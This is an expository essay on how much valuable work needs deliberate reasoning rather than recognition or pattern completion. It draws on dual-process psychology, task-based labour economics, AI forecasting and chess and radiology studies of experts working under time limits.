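# How Much Valuable Work Needs Deliberate Reasoning Rather Than Pattern Completion

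## The question, its origins and the ideas it rests on

People do some of their work by recognising a situation and producing the response that usually fits it. Other work requires them to hold a problem in mind and work through it step by step. How much economically valuable work is of each kind became a practical question when language models began to write fluent text that did not always make sense. The answer affects how far AI could change the economy before it has general reasoning, the ability to work through unfamiliar problems in any field about as reliably as a capable person.

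Deliberate reasoning and pattern completion both occur in an ordinary hour of work. In an invented example, a claims handler on an insurance company's motor desk opens a claim for a cracked windscreen, looks at the photograph, the policy and the glazier's quote, and approves it in under three minutes. The handler approves seven more small claims in the same way. A customer's email seems angrier than its wording, so the handler phones instead of writing back. In these first 25 minutes, the handler has made every judgement immediately, from experience.

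The next file is an £18,000 claim for a collision at a junction, and the two drivers disagree about what happened. The handler has to keep both accounts in mind, work out where each car must have been for either account to be true, compare that with the dents in the photographs, and then apply a policy clause that changed a month before the accident. This takes half an hour. In the last five minutes, the handler thinks a repair invoice looks wrong but cannot say why, so they add it up line by line and find one bumper billed twice.

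Nine of the eleven decisions in that hour were made by recognition, but they took less than half the time, and the junction claim involved more money than all the small claims combined. The invoice required both recognition, to notice that something was wrong, and deliberation, to work out what it was. Any figure for "the share of work that needs reasoning" therefore depends on whether the analyst counts decisions, time or money, and on how they classify mixed cases.

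### Two kinds of thinking

Psychologists have built dual-process theories around this difference. The popular labels are System 1 for fast intuition and System 2 for slow reflection. Keith Stanovich used those labels in 1999 as neutral names for the two sets of properties, but later dropped them. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) uses the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing instead, because "System 1" suggests a single mechanism in the brain when there are many.

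Their definition is based on working memory, the small store in which a person keeps a few items active while using them. Type 2 processing uses it heavily. It also involves what they call cognitive decoupling, as when the handler supposes that the red car was already in the junction and works out what would then be true, while keeping the supposition separate from what she believes. Type 1 processing needs no working memory and runs automatically once triggered. In plain words, Type 2 processing is deliberate reasoning. The Type 1 processing that matters most in skilled work is recognition, which is fast, effortless judgement learned from many earlier cases.

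Textbook lists also contrast the two types of thinking as fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, and biased and correct. Evans and Stanovich say these features typically accompany the two types, but warn against using any of them as a definition. Some Type 2 thinking is fast, and deliberate reasoning can produce a wrong answer. Speed is therefore only a rough test of which type of thinking a task involves, and the same caution applies to rules of thumb such as Andrew Ng's about tasks that take a person less than a second of thought.

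In their account, Type 1 processing generates a default answer, which Type 2 processing may then change. Psychologists still dispute how the two interact, as the review *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* explains. If the account is right, most deliberate work starts from a recognised default, and cases like the mixed invoice are common.

Judgements based on recognition can be very good. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. A person's confidence is not a reliable guide to that quality. A claims handler who has seen thousands of windscreen claims meets both conditions, but may meet neither when faced with a new kind of fraud and still feel just as sure.

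### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, such as drafting a letter or checking an invoice, and ask which of them a machine could take over. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) set out the standard version of this approach in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, to explain why demand for college graduates had risen as computers spread. They called a task routine if a machine could carry it out by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them as code. Their routine examples included record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly, while their non-routine examples included legal writing, medical diagnosis, managing people and driving a truck.

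They then matched official descriptions of occupations to American employment data from 1960 to 1998 and measured each year's work on a 1960 scale, with that year's average for each type of task set at the 50th percentile. By 1998 non-routine analytic work had risen to about the 59th percentile and non-routine interactive work, such as managing and persuading, to the 62nd. Routine cognitive work had dropped to the 44th. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest, and their model could explain 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, so job titles are a poor record of the work people do.

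It is tempting to read "routine" as "recognition" and "non-routine" as "deliberate reasoning". That is a mistake, and a costly one for an estimate of this sort. Routine describes whether someone can write the rules down. Recognition describes what happens in the head of the person doing the task. The two distinctions cross:

| | Recognition in people | Deliberate reasoning in people |
|---|---|---|
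| **Routine task** | Seeing that a form has no signature | Working out a long sum by hand |
| **Non-routine task** | Driving through city traffic; reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque | Forming and testing a hypothesis; legal writing |

The driving and handwriting examples are from Autor and colleagues, who describe both as easy for most adults but beyond the software of that time. Their explanation comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Instruction in the theory of the motor car cannot replace a driver's skill, because the driver cannot state what the skill consists of. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox. It prevents programmers from automating such tasks when they must spell out every instruction.

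A machine learning system needs a large stock of examples, but nobody has to state the rules for it. In 2003 Autor and colleagues said in a footnote, fairly at the time, that neural networks and similar software had played little part in the computer revolution. Since then, machines have become able to do more of the work in the lower left cell of the table. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that self-driving cars are already on the roads and are much safer than human drivers. The boundary between routine and non-routine work still describes the limits of conventional software well, but machines that learn from examples can now do some of the work beyond it.

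### Effort in people and difficulty for machines

The tasks that people do by recognition may not be the same tasks that AI does by pattern completion, which means producing an answer directly from what it learned in training without first working through intermediate steps. This possible mismatch makes an estimate much harder. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child remained difficult or impossible for them. He explained this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that natural selection has refined seeing and moving for so long that they feel effortless, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people are still bad at it.

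Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, used the paradox to forecast which work AI would automate first. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes by his figure, and recording a brain's connections would take something like 100 terabytes, so evolution cannot have encoded finished skills in the genes. It can only have shaped how the brain learns, and it will have done that best for old skills that mattered greatly to survival and reproduction. AI should therefore catch up early on recent skills with plentiful training data. Erdil expected it to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering and digital art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. As a rough indicator, he suggested that the wider the gap between an average person and the best people after equal training, the sooner automation should come.

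Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard they are for people and for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find neither group interesting, so they work on the remaining tasks, which show the pattern because of how researchers chose them. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning abruptly improved it around 2012, and that AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as law or science was still unsolved when he wrote in January 2026. That last point is partly out of date, since AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures later that year. However, computers can check mathematical proofs, and Narayanan suggested that progress depends on having such checks, which legal argument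 lacks.

His criticism is a strong reason not to treat Moravec's paradox as a law that predicts the next breakthrough. But the effort a task takes a person is still a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine. A mechanic who feels that a bolt is about to shear and an insurance handler who sees that a windscreen claim is fine are both using recognition, but the handler's cues are all in a file that a computer can read. An analyst therefore needs to estimate separately how much work people do by recognition and how much of that work AI can do by pattern completion.

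### Where the question came from

People suspected that much human output needs little thought before the current language models existed. In a blog post, *Better Babblers*, the economist Robin Hanson described writing as knowledge of how words correlate. The lowest order of this knowledge is knowing which words are common, the next is knowing which word tends to follow another, and higher orders extend to sentences and chapters. Simple statistics on a large collection of text capture the low orders, and machine learning captures somewhat higher ones. Hanson thought that only a "deep" structure of concepts can produce the correlations beyond those.

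He then argued that people often manage without the deep structure. After eighteen years of marking essays, he believed that the median student had learned mostly which words go together. He said that most students get an exam question wrong when the conceptual answer differs from the one that word associations suggest. He called this babbling, and applied the term to most polite conversation and to much of what public intellectuals say on subjects they do not understand. The exam question is a good design for a test, but the rest is a professor's impression, and it concerns talk, most of which is unpaid.

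Sarah Constantin extended the idea from talk to thinking in general. In 2017 she proposed that machine learning did what people do effortlessly, such as recognising patterns and moving skilfully, but not effortful attention or the explicit reasoning that depends on it. This was a guess based on the tasks at which neural networks then excelled. Two years later OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that continued any text it was given, and Constantin (2019) used samples of its output to support her argument in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. The samples looked to her like real news stories and press releases when she skimmed them, but stopped making sense when she read them carefully. One described a species of unicorn with a distinctive horn and in the next sentence gave the animals four horns. She concluded that OpenAI had passed the Turing test "against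 humans on autopilot", meaning that readers who weren't concentrating could take the model's text for a person's.

Her evidence was informal. OpenAI had picked the samples, and the readers were Constantin and a few acquaintances, some of whom found nothing wrong even when asked to look. She also reported that the job applicants she had interviewed all seemed bright, but the vast majority then failed a simple mathematical problem. Commenters replied that they could usually tell how clever someone was from conversation, and she conceded that she had probably assumed that everyone's experience matched her own. The samples show that inattentive readers miss absurdities, but not that people produce their own work in the same way, let alone that an employer would pay for work of that quality. An insurer, for example, would soon notice absurd errors in a settlement letter.

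### From direct answers to reasoning models

GPT-2 and the models that followed it over the next few years normally answered at once. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a fixed amount of computation for each. If the first token of the reply has to be the answer, the model must do all the work in that one pass. By 2022 researchers had found that large models solved many more arithmetic and logic problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. The model uses the steps it has already written to produce the next ones, so the text serves as a scratchpad for partial results, somewhat like a person's working memory.

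Developers then began to train for this directly, and OpenAI's o1 made the approach widely known in 2024. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Models trained this way learned to write long chains of steps, try another route when one failed and go back over their own mistakes. Many leading models now offer this behaviour as a "reasoning mode" that users can turn up, down or off. Constantin's statement that explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning was a fair description of the systems of 2019, but it is false of those of 2026.

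For that reason, the meaning of "pattern-based system" has narrowed. The term used to describe every language model, but it now describes a model that answers without intermediate steps, either because it never learned to write them or because someone has switched reasoning mode off. Such a model isn't necessarily weak, since a current model with reasoning mode off is far more capable than GPT-2 was. It can also include steps in its answer if the question invites an explanation, and a careful experiment has to prevent that.

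### Why the share matters

If most valuable work is recognition, and pattern completion can do most of that recognition, AI could have large economic effects well before anyone builds a system that can reason generally. Governments and firms that were waiting for general reasoning as a warning sign would then respond too late. If most of what customers pay for depends on deliberate steps, the same systems would handle the windscreen claims but not the junction claim, and the effect on output would be modest until their reasoning improved.

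We cannot decide between these cases from hours alone. Constantin thought in 2017 that effortful thinking takes up a minority of a normal day but matters out of proportion to that time. It is just as easy to overestimate how much work needs deliberate reasoning, because a machine need not do a task the way a person does. Autor and colleagues pointed out that cash machines replaced many of a bank teller's functions without being able to verify a signature. According to Erdil, many language models can take in 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, which would take a person hours of concentration. Pattern completion may therefore be enough for some work that people do deliberately.

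Reasoning mode has complicated the question but not settled it. A model can reason through hard problems in some fields and still be unreliable in others, so systems now span a wide range between pure pattern completion and general reasoning, and forecasters have to specify which kind they assume.

To estimate how much valuable work needs deliberate reasoning, an analyst first chooses a test that separates it from recognition. The analyst then measures how skilled people actually work and how often jobs require deliberation, followed by what AI systems can do on the same tasks with reasoning mode on and off. The analyst must convert the resulting share of tasks into a share of economic value before using it to support a forecast, and must then check the forecast against what has happened in the economy so far.

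## Choosing a test for deliberate reasoning

Payrolls and job descriptions don't record deliberate reasoning, so an analyst who wants to know how much work depends on it needs a practical test. There are four main candidates. In the process test, a psychologist checks whether a piece of work engages working memory. In the time test, an observer measures how long a skilled person has to think. In the manual test, a programmer asks whether anyone could write down a complete procedure for the work. In the loss test, an experimenter stops people from deliberating and measures how much worse their results get.

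These tests can classify the same work differently. Long division on paper fills working memory and takes a minute or so, so it counts as deliberate under the process and time tests, but a school textbook contains the whole procedure. Readers can compare two estimates of the share of work that needs reasoning only if they know which test each analyst used.

### The process test

Evans and Stanovich define deliberate reasoning by its use of working memory, so the process test comes closest to measuring it directly. Experimenters can't observe working memory directly, so they limit the memory or time available by having people solve a problem while memorising something else, or against a deadline. If people then give a predictable intuitive answer instead of a better one, the better answer probably depended on the memory or time they lost.

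The best-studied case uses short logical arguments. In three experiments that Evans and two co-workers published in 1983, people judged only whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They accepted 89 per cent of valid arguments with believable conclusions but 56 per cent of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, they accepted 71 per cent with believable conclusions and 10 per cent with unbelievable ones. When later experiments added time pressure or a memory load, people relied more on belief and less on logic. Evans and Stanovich point out that people's errors under load moved towards the intuitive answer, whereas the errors would have been random if the load had merely made the task harder.

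This test is hard to use in real workplaces. No hospital would let a psychologist give a surgeon a memory task during an operation. Interviewing the surgeon afterwards is not a safe substitute, because workers may describe reasoning that never took place. People seem to do this in a well-known puzzle, in which four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must pick which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choice is A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than 3 can break the rule. About 10 per cent of people get this right. Most choose A alone or A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them, but then use the puzzle's logic to justify their choice.

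### Whether the features go together

An analyst would not need laboratory tests if some visible feature, such as speed or lack of effort, always came with recognition. The Yale psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that no one has grounds to assume this. Psychologists often sort thinking into two types by whether it is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable, but Melnikoff and Bargh said nobody had ever shown that these four features correlate.

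The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* gives two counterexamples to the idea that unconscious or uncontrollable processes are also unintentional. Skilled typing is unconscious because typists do not monitor each keystroke, but it is intentional because they never start typing without meaning to. The second example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Nearly everyone new to the puzzle first thinks the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5 cents. People cannot control that first thought, and no experimenter has found a way to make them think of 8 or 13 cents instead, but it comes only to people who intend to solve the puzzle.

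Evans and Stanovich had already answered an earlier version of this criticism. Two other critics had said that if six paired features defined the two types, only two of the 64 possible combinations should ever occur. Evans and Stanovich called this a straw man because they hold that most such features typically accompany a type but don't define it. In 2018 they joined Pennycook and colleagues in replying to Melnikoff and Bargh that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that divides the two types. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) answered that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else predicts nothing. They also quoted several passages in which the defenders described one type as fast and the other as slow.

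That rejoinder works against the wording of the reply, but less well against the 2013 theory, which does make predictions, such as how memory load affects logical arguments. The critics' practical point matters more for estimating how much work needs deliberate reasoning. An analyst who labels every quick or unconscious act as recognition assumes a correlation that nobody has established across jobs. Sherman and Klein (2023) likewise conclude that researchers must test which features a process has.

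### The time test

Timing people is much easier than loading their memories while they work. Ng (2016), who then led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu, gave business executives the best-known version of the time test in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*. He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian and finding abusive posts.

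He based the rule on supervised learning, in which software learns from many correct examples how to turn an input into a simple response. Engineers needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures to build a program that detects people in photographs. The rule therefore describes the systems of 2016 and sets no upper limit on what language models that work in steps can do.

In a talk, *AI is the new electricity*, Ng called his rule "highly imperfect" and described a security guard's job as many one-second judgements strung together. But almost any mental work breaks down into quick steps. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* uses the example of 17 × 24. Someone may see at once that 10 × 24 is 240, then find that 7 × 24 is 168, and add the two to get 408. Each step is close to automatic, and the effort is in remembering 240 while doing the rest. A guard rarely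 has to remember an earlier result, because the judgement about one minute of video seldom depends on the minute before. An eight-hour shift at the monitors can therefore be mostly recognition, even though a ten-second sum takes deliberate reasoning.

A typical person is also a poor yardstick for skilled work. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo compares machines with experts instead, and treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a scale rather than a threshold. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts who are given time t for each task, on most cognitive tasks. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at answering trivia questions and recognising objects, and a one-minute AGI at answering questions about a short passage. At one hour the tasks include exams, medical diagnoses and legal opinions, and at one month they include supervising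 large projects. Ngo judged the systems of 2023 to be one-second AGIs and nearly one-minute AGIs.

Ngo's definition limits the experts' time but not the machine's, so a system that outperforms experts who are given one hour could have reached its answers by reasoning or by pattern completion. The scale measures how much expert thinking a machine can replace, which is useful to an employer, but it does not distinguish between these two methods.

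Tasks of the same length can also differ in the thinking they involve. A commenter on Ngo's post compared summarising a 10,000-page book with designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Both might take a person a month, but the commenter argued that the lidar work is much harder for AI because the designer has to build a web of new concepts. Ngo replied that an expert who spent a month on the summary would also build one. He conceded that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but he expected this to happen over a shorter period than people who don't use his scale would think. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* describes later work by the evaluation organisation METR, which measured the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long the tasks take people.

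### The manual test

A task passes the manual test if someone could write instructions complete enough for a machine to follow. This is how Autor and colleagues define a routine task. Routine and deliberate work overlap only in part, and machines have come to each of the four combinations by a different route:

| | Deliberate for most people | Not deliberate for most people |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Long division. Ordinary software took this over long ago. | Seeing that a gauge on a steel line reads too high. A sensor and a fixed rule are enough. |
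| **Not routine** | Working out which driver's account of a collision can be true. Nobody can write complete rules, so a machine needs some other method. | Recognising a face. Machines learned this from large numbers of examples. |

The result can also depend on the setting. Autor and colleagues class moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line as routine, because the car and the glass arrive in the same position every time. A fitter who replaces a windscreen at the roadside can't rely on that. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's 1960 observation that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility in the machine. A firm can sometimes make a task routine by rearranging the work around it, without any advance in AI.

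Economists who used this test to predict the limits of automation often set them too low. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, collects examples. A 2013 paper described taking restaurant orders as hard to automate, and later that year two American chains announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. A 2015 paper made the same claim about identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app did it within the year. Susskind adds that Ng's rule reverses the economists' prediction. People cannot explain many of the things they do in under a second, and Ng expected AI to automate such quick tasks early.

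There are two explanations for these failures. Autor, writing alone in 2014, suggested that machine learning infers rules that people follow but can't state. On that view, a manual exists after all. Susskind argues that a machine need not follow people's rules at all. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by evaluating 200 million possible moves a second, which no human player does. A system that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs drew on 129,450 past cases, more than a doctor could review in a lifetime. Only Susskind's explanation covers Deep Blue. On either explanation, an analyst can use the manual test to identify what ordinary software can do, but not to set a limit for AI.

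### The loss test

The loss test measures, in terms an employer would recognise, how much worse the work is if nobody stops to think. An experimenter uses the same deadlines and memory loads as in the process test but looks at the quality of the result, regardless of how the worker reached it.

Limiting deliberation lowers accuracy on classic reasoning puzzles less than the older theory suggests. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, cites one of the largest studies, by Lawson, Larrick and Soll. In that study, limiting deliberation lowered average accuracy from 62 to 52 per cent across a wide range of problems designed to mislead intuition.

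De Neys also reviews experiments that collect two answers to each problem. People first give the earliest answer that comes to mind, under a deadline, a memory load or both, and then see the problem again with unlimited time. Those who finished with the right answer had typically started with it, which is evidence against the view that sound reasoning usually works by correcting a bad intuition. Deliberation only rarely corrected a wrong first answer. Even people who settled on the intuitive error often took longer and felt less confident than on a version of the problem where the intuitive answer was correct, which suggests that they had some sense of the better answer.

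These findings are a strong reason not to assume that a problem needs deliberation just because it looks like a logic problem. They do not show that work in general would lose only ten points. The puzzles take a minute or less, and many depend on simple arithmetic that educated adults have practised for years. None resembles a junction claim with two conflicting accounts.

The size of a loss also depends on the baseline. If Q is the share of answers people get right when free to think, and q is the share when they are not, the relative loss from a baseline of zero is (Q − q) / Q. For the figures from Lawson and colleagues, this is (62 − 52) / 62, or about 16 per cent. If every problem had offered two options, guessing alone would have scored 50 per cent. People free to think would have scored 12 points above chance, and the constraints would have removed ten of those points, a loss of 83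 per cent. The real problems varied, and many tempt people towards one particular error, so chance is not the right baseline for them either. For paid work, a sensible baseline is the quality below which a customer would refuse to pay.

De Neys concedes that no time limit or amount of cognitive load marks the point where deliberation stops. When people succeed under these constraints, a sceptic can say that they still reasoned a little. Harsher constraints typically did not change the results, which is reassuring, but experimenters can only compare more deliberation with less.

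Something also has to trigger deliberation. On the standard account, the deliberate process monitors intuitive answers and steps in when it disagrees. De Neys replies that it could disagree only if it had already worked out its own answer, so it must already have been running. The trigger must be something faster, as when the claims handler felt that an invoice looked wrong before adding it up. A loss test would show that the handler needs to add up the invoice, but it would not count the hunch that prompted this check.

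### Novices, experts and the tasks themselves

The hardest problem, which affects all of these tests except the manual test, is that "needs reasoning" may describe the worker and not the task. Evans and Stanovich accept that rules and decisions become automatic with enough practice. A trainee claims handler, for example, reads a windscreen claim line by line, while a colleague with ten years' experience approves it at a glance.

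Ng's test is based on a typical person, while Ngo's is based on experts. A chess position that a grandmaster reads in a second fails Ng's test, because a typical person would have to think hard about it, but passes Ngo's. Ngo uses experts because most people have so little experience of most tasks that beating them at coding or chess means little. For estimating paid work, Ngo's choice is better because employers mostly pay people who already know the job.

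Timing experts, however, can leave out the time they spent learning. The commenter who raised the lidar example had puzzled over an unusual design for a month or two. After that, he could list the consequences of using a weaker laser as soon as someone suggested it. Timing only his reply would record one second of recognition and miss the month or two of deliberation that made it possible. Ngo answered that the research is a one-month task and that quizzing AI on one expert's specialism is an unfair comparison. Both points can be right if the analyst states where the task begins. Analysts can time work on established products from the moment the file opens, but they should include the learning when they time work on something new.

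Some work still requires deliberation after long practice because it keeps presenting new situations. Evans and Stanovich say that people deliberate when difficulty, novelty and motivation combine. Every disputed collision has its own layout, speeds and damage, so even an experienced handler has to work out who was where. Opponents can also make a once reliable skill unreliable. Evans and Stanovich call an environment hostile when other people learn which cues trigger a quick response and arrange them to their own advantage. For example, a fraudster who discovers that handlers approve small claims with tidy photographs without much thought will submit claims like that, and handlers will have to go back to examining them deliberately.

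A workable definition is that a task requires deliberation from people if they still couldn't do it well by recognition after long practice with good feedback. How workers do the task today is a separate question, and so is what a machine would need. For example, workers deliberate over 17 × 24, but a pocket calculator follows a fixed procedure. A grandmaster sees a good move at once, whereas Deep Blue had to search through millions of positions.

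### Matching the test to the measurement

For studies of skilled people at work, the loss test is usually the most informative, provided that someone can score the results. Researchers can compare the same experts with and without time to think, and use the process test to check that the experts spent that time thinking rather than reading or typing. Neither test is practical across hundreds of occupations, so a count for a whole economy has to rely on raters who judge written task descriptions. The raters are guessing the result of a process test, and they need to be told whether to imagine a trainee or an experienced worker.

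The time test suits trials of AI on complete pieces of paid work. The hours a professional would take are easy to record and price, and the result holds whether or not the machine reasons. The loss test is better for measuring how much the machine's own reasoning contributes. It is easier to run on a language model than on a person, because an experimenter can switch reasoning mode off and give the model the same task again. An analyst also needs the difference in quality to put a monetary value on tasks, since a ten-point drop in accuracy may cost little in sorting email and a great deal in settling claims.

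The manual test has a narrower use, which is to identify work that ordinary software could already do, such as long division. An analyst should subtract that work before crediting any gain to AI.

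## Measuring how much skilled work runs on recognition

To apply the loss test to skilled people, a researcher needs experts, a way to score their results and a way to take away their thinking time. Tournament chess provides all three, because players compete against a clock, ratings place them on a common scale and computers can judge their moves. Hospitals provide some of these, and firefighting provides very few. The evidence from all these fields measures what human experts lose when they can't deliberate, which may differ from what an AI system loses with reasoning mode off.

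### Fast chess

A chess player may recognise the type of position on the board, which brings a plausible move to mind. The player may also search, by imagining a move, the opponent's reply and the resulting position. Search uses working memory heavily, and fast games leave little time for it.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared players' ratings with their results in three samples of blitz tournaments, where a whole game takes about five minutes of thinking time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in ratings, although the players had less than 5 per cent of the normal time. The lowest figure was 64 per cent, according to Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*. These figures correspond to correlations of 0.9 and 0.8, so players who are strong at normal speed are usually strong at blitz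 too. Burns also found that the fast clock narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker players, as expected if search matters, but that this effect was smaller among better players.

Two earlier studies also suggested that masters need little time. In 1988 Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared three masters with three weaker club players, and only the weaker players seemed to play worse in blitz than in slow games. However, a chess expert had scored the moves using his own judgment, and his scores for the slow games did not separate the masters from the weaker players, whom they should have beaten almost every time. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon studied Kasparov's matches against several masters at once. They called his rating in these matches only slightly lower than usual, but it fell from 2750 to 2646. Vidulich and Tsang note that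 this drop would have moved him from first in the world to about 60th.

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst measured how much worse grandmasters' moves become when they have less time to think, which ratings and results do not show. They had a computer check games between the same top grandmasters at two speeds, about three minutes a move and under 30 seconds a move. They counted as a blunder any move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the computer's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones, and the blunders in the fast games were about half a pawn larger.

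Chabris and Hearst called this loss substantial, but Gobet disagreed in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. Thinking time had fallen more than sixfold, while blunders had risen by 36.5 per cent, or fewer than two extra blunders per 1,000 moves. He argued that blunders should have risen much more if search were the key to strong play. He added that counting large blunders is a crude measure, since top players probably lose more games through accumulated small errors. The count also depends on the software. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the same fast games with a newer program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves.

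Vidulich and Tsang dealt with the problem of small errors by counting every move that was worse than the computer's best. They used 104 pairs of games that 20 grandmasters had played against the same opponents in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee, at an average of either three minutes or 7.5 seconds a move:

| | Slow games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Moves worse than the best | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of those errors, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
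| Average loss over all scored moves, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Eighteen of the 20 players did worse at blitz. The extra loss of 0.18 pawns a move adds up to more than five pawns over 30 moves, and a lead of one pawn is already considerable. This is good evidence that even the best players depend on deliberation, and it probably understates how much, because blitz still allows some search. Players can think while the opponent's clock is running, and strong players save time for the moves that need it.

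Moxley and colleagues (2012) studied what chess players gain from thinking longer about a single move by having them think aloud for up to five minutes about each position. The moves players finally chose were better than the first moves they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first idea in 73 per cent of easy positions but only 22 per cent of difficult ones. However, the first move a player mentions doesn't come from recognition alone. *Intuition in chess* notes that players typically spend a couple of minutes taking in a position before they propose a move, so the measured gain leaves out any deliberation in those minutes.

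### Quick decisions that players choose to make

Comparing quick decisions with slow ones is not enough to show whether thinking helps or harms. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) examined more than 215,000 moves by professionals and found that the longer a player spent on a move, the less likely it was to be the best one. In slow games, that likelihood was about two percentage points lower for each extra minute. The pattern held for the same player within the same game, and after adjusting for how much calculation a computer needed. Their likely explanation is that players spend longer on positions they find harder. The study did not assign thinking times at random, so it does not show what would have happened if a player had moved sooner.

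Players also seem to recognise when thinking will help, which is part of their skill. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed over 12 million online games. For each position, they compared the move a chess program chose after a very shallow search with its choice after a deep one. Players had spent longer thinking where the deep search found a much better move, and this link was closer in stronger players. The measure shows how much search improves a computer's move, which only approximates how much thinking improves a person's.

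Vidulich and Tsang studied 11 world chess championship matches between seven champions, who each had 150 minutes for their first 40 moves. Between moves 21 and 45, the players made just under a quarter of their moves in less than a minute. These quick moves usually damaged the player's position less than slow ones did, but the damage rose sharply in the last five moves before the deadline. The champions played well at speed when they had decided that a position was simple, but they played badly when the clock forced them to hurry.

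Move times alone don't show that a quarter of championship chess is recognition. A champion may have worked out a quick reply during the opponent's turn, and a slow move may begin with a recognised idea that the player then spends ten minutes checking.

### Why explained variance is not a share of work

Burns's figure of 81 per cent is a share of the variance in ratings, so it means that fast play predicts most of the difference in rating between one player and another. It doesn't show how much every player loses by playing fast, and so it can't be read as the share of chess, or of skilled work in general, that runs on recognition.

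People's scores when rushed can predict their normal scores perfectly even when much of their work needs deliberation. In an invented example, three claims handlers settle 95, 90 and 85 of every 100 claims correctly when they are free to think, and 65, 60 and 55 when their manager makes them decide at a glance. The rushed scores explain 100 per cent of the variance in their normal scores. Yet each handler gets 30 more claims per 100 wrong when rushed, so on average a third of the claims they used to settle correctly depended on deliberation.

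Conversely, if all three handlers still scored about 88 when rushed, but in a different order, their rushed scores might explain almost none of the variance even though their work had hardly suffered. Estimating how much of the work runs on recognition requires the average drop in score, which a correlation does not measure.

### X-rays at a glance

Radiologists come close to this reverse case. Researchers test their first impressions by showing them a medical image for a fraction of a second, too briefly for their eyes to search it. When Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine did this with chest X-rays in 1975, experienced radiologists noticed more than 70 per cent of the abnormalities in a fifth of a second, according to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues, 2022).

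A hit rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a radiologist could find every abnormality by calling every film abnormal. Bilalić and colleagues report the radiologists' sensitivity as a d′ of 1. This score is the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate after each is converted to a position on a normal curve, so guessing scores 0. With 70 per cent hits, a d′ of 1 implies that the radiologists also called about 32 per cent of healthy films abnormal. That is remarkable for a fifth of a second, but not accurate enough for a hospital to rely on.

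*Lung lesions* (Oestmann, Greene and colleagues, 1988) measured the loss more directly. Four observers looked at chest X-rays from 40 patients with obvious lung cancers, 40 with subtle ones and 40 healthy people. The table gives the share of cancers they detected when they wrongly flagged 20 per cent of healthy people. Flagging films at random at that rate would also catch 20 per cent of the cancers, so 20 is a sensible baseline for the loss.

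| | Quarter of a second | Unlimited time | Loss above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious cancers | 70% | 98% | 36% |
| Subtle cancers | 30% | 74% | 81% |

The same experts doing the same task lost about a third of their performance on one set of films and four fifths on the other. A single figure for "reading X-rays" would therefore depend mostly on the mix of cases. Oestmann and colleagues used equal numbers of subtle and obvious cancers to suit their experiment, not to match a hospital's patients.

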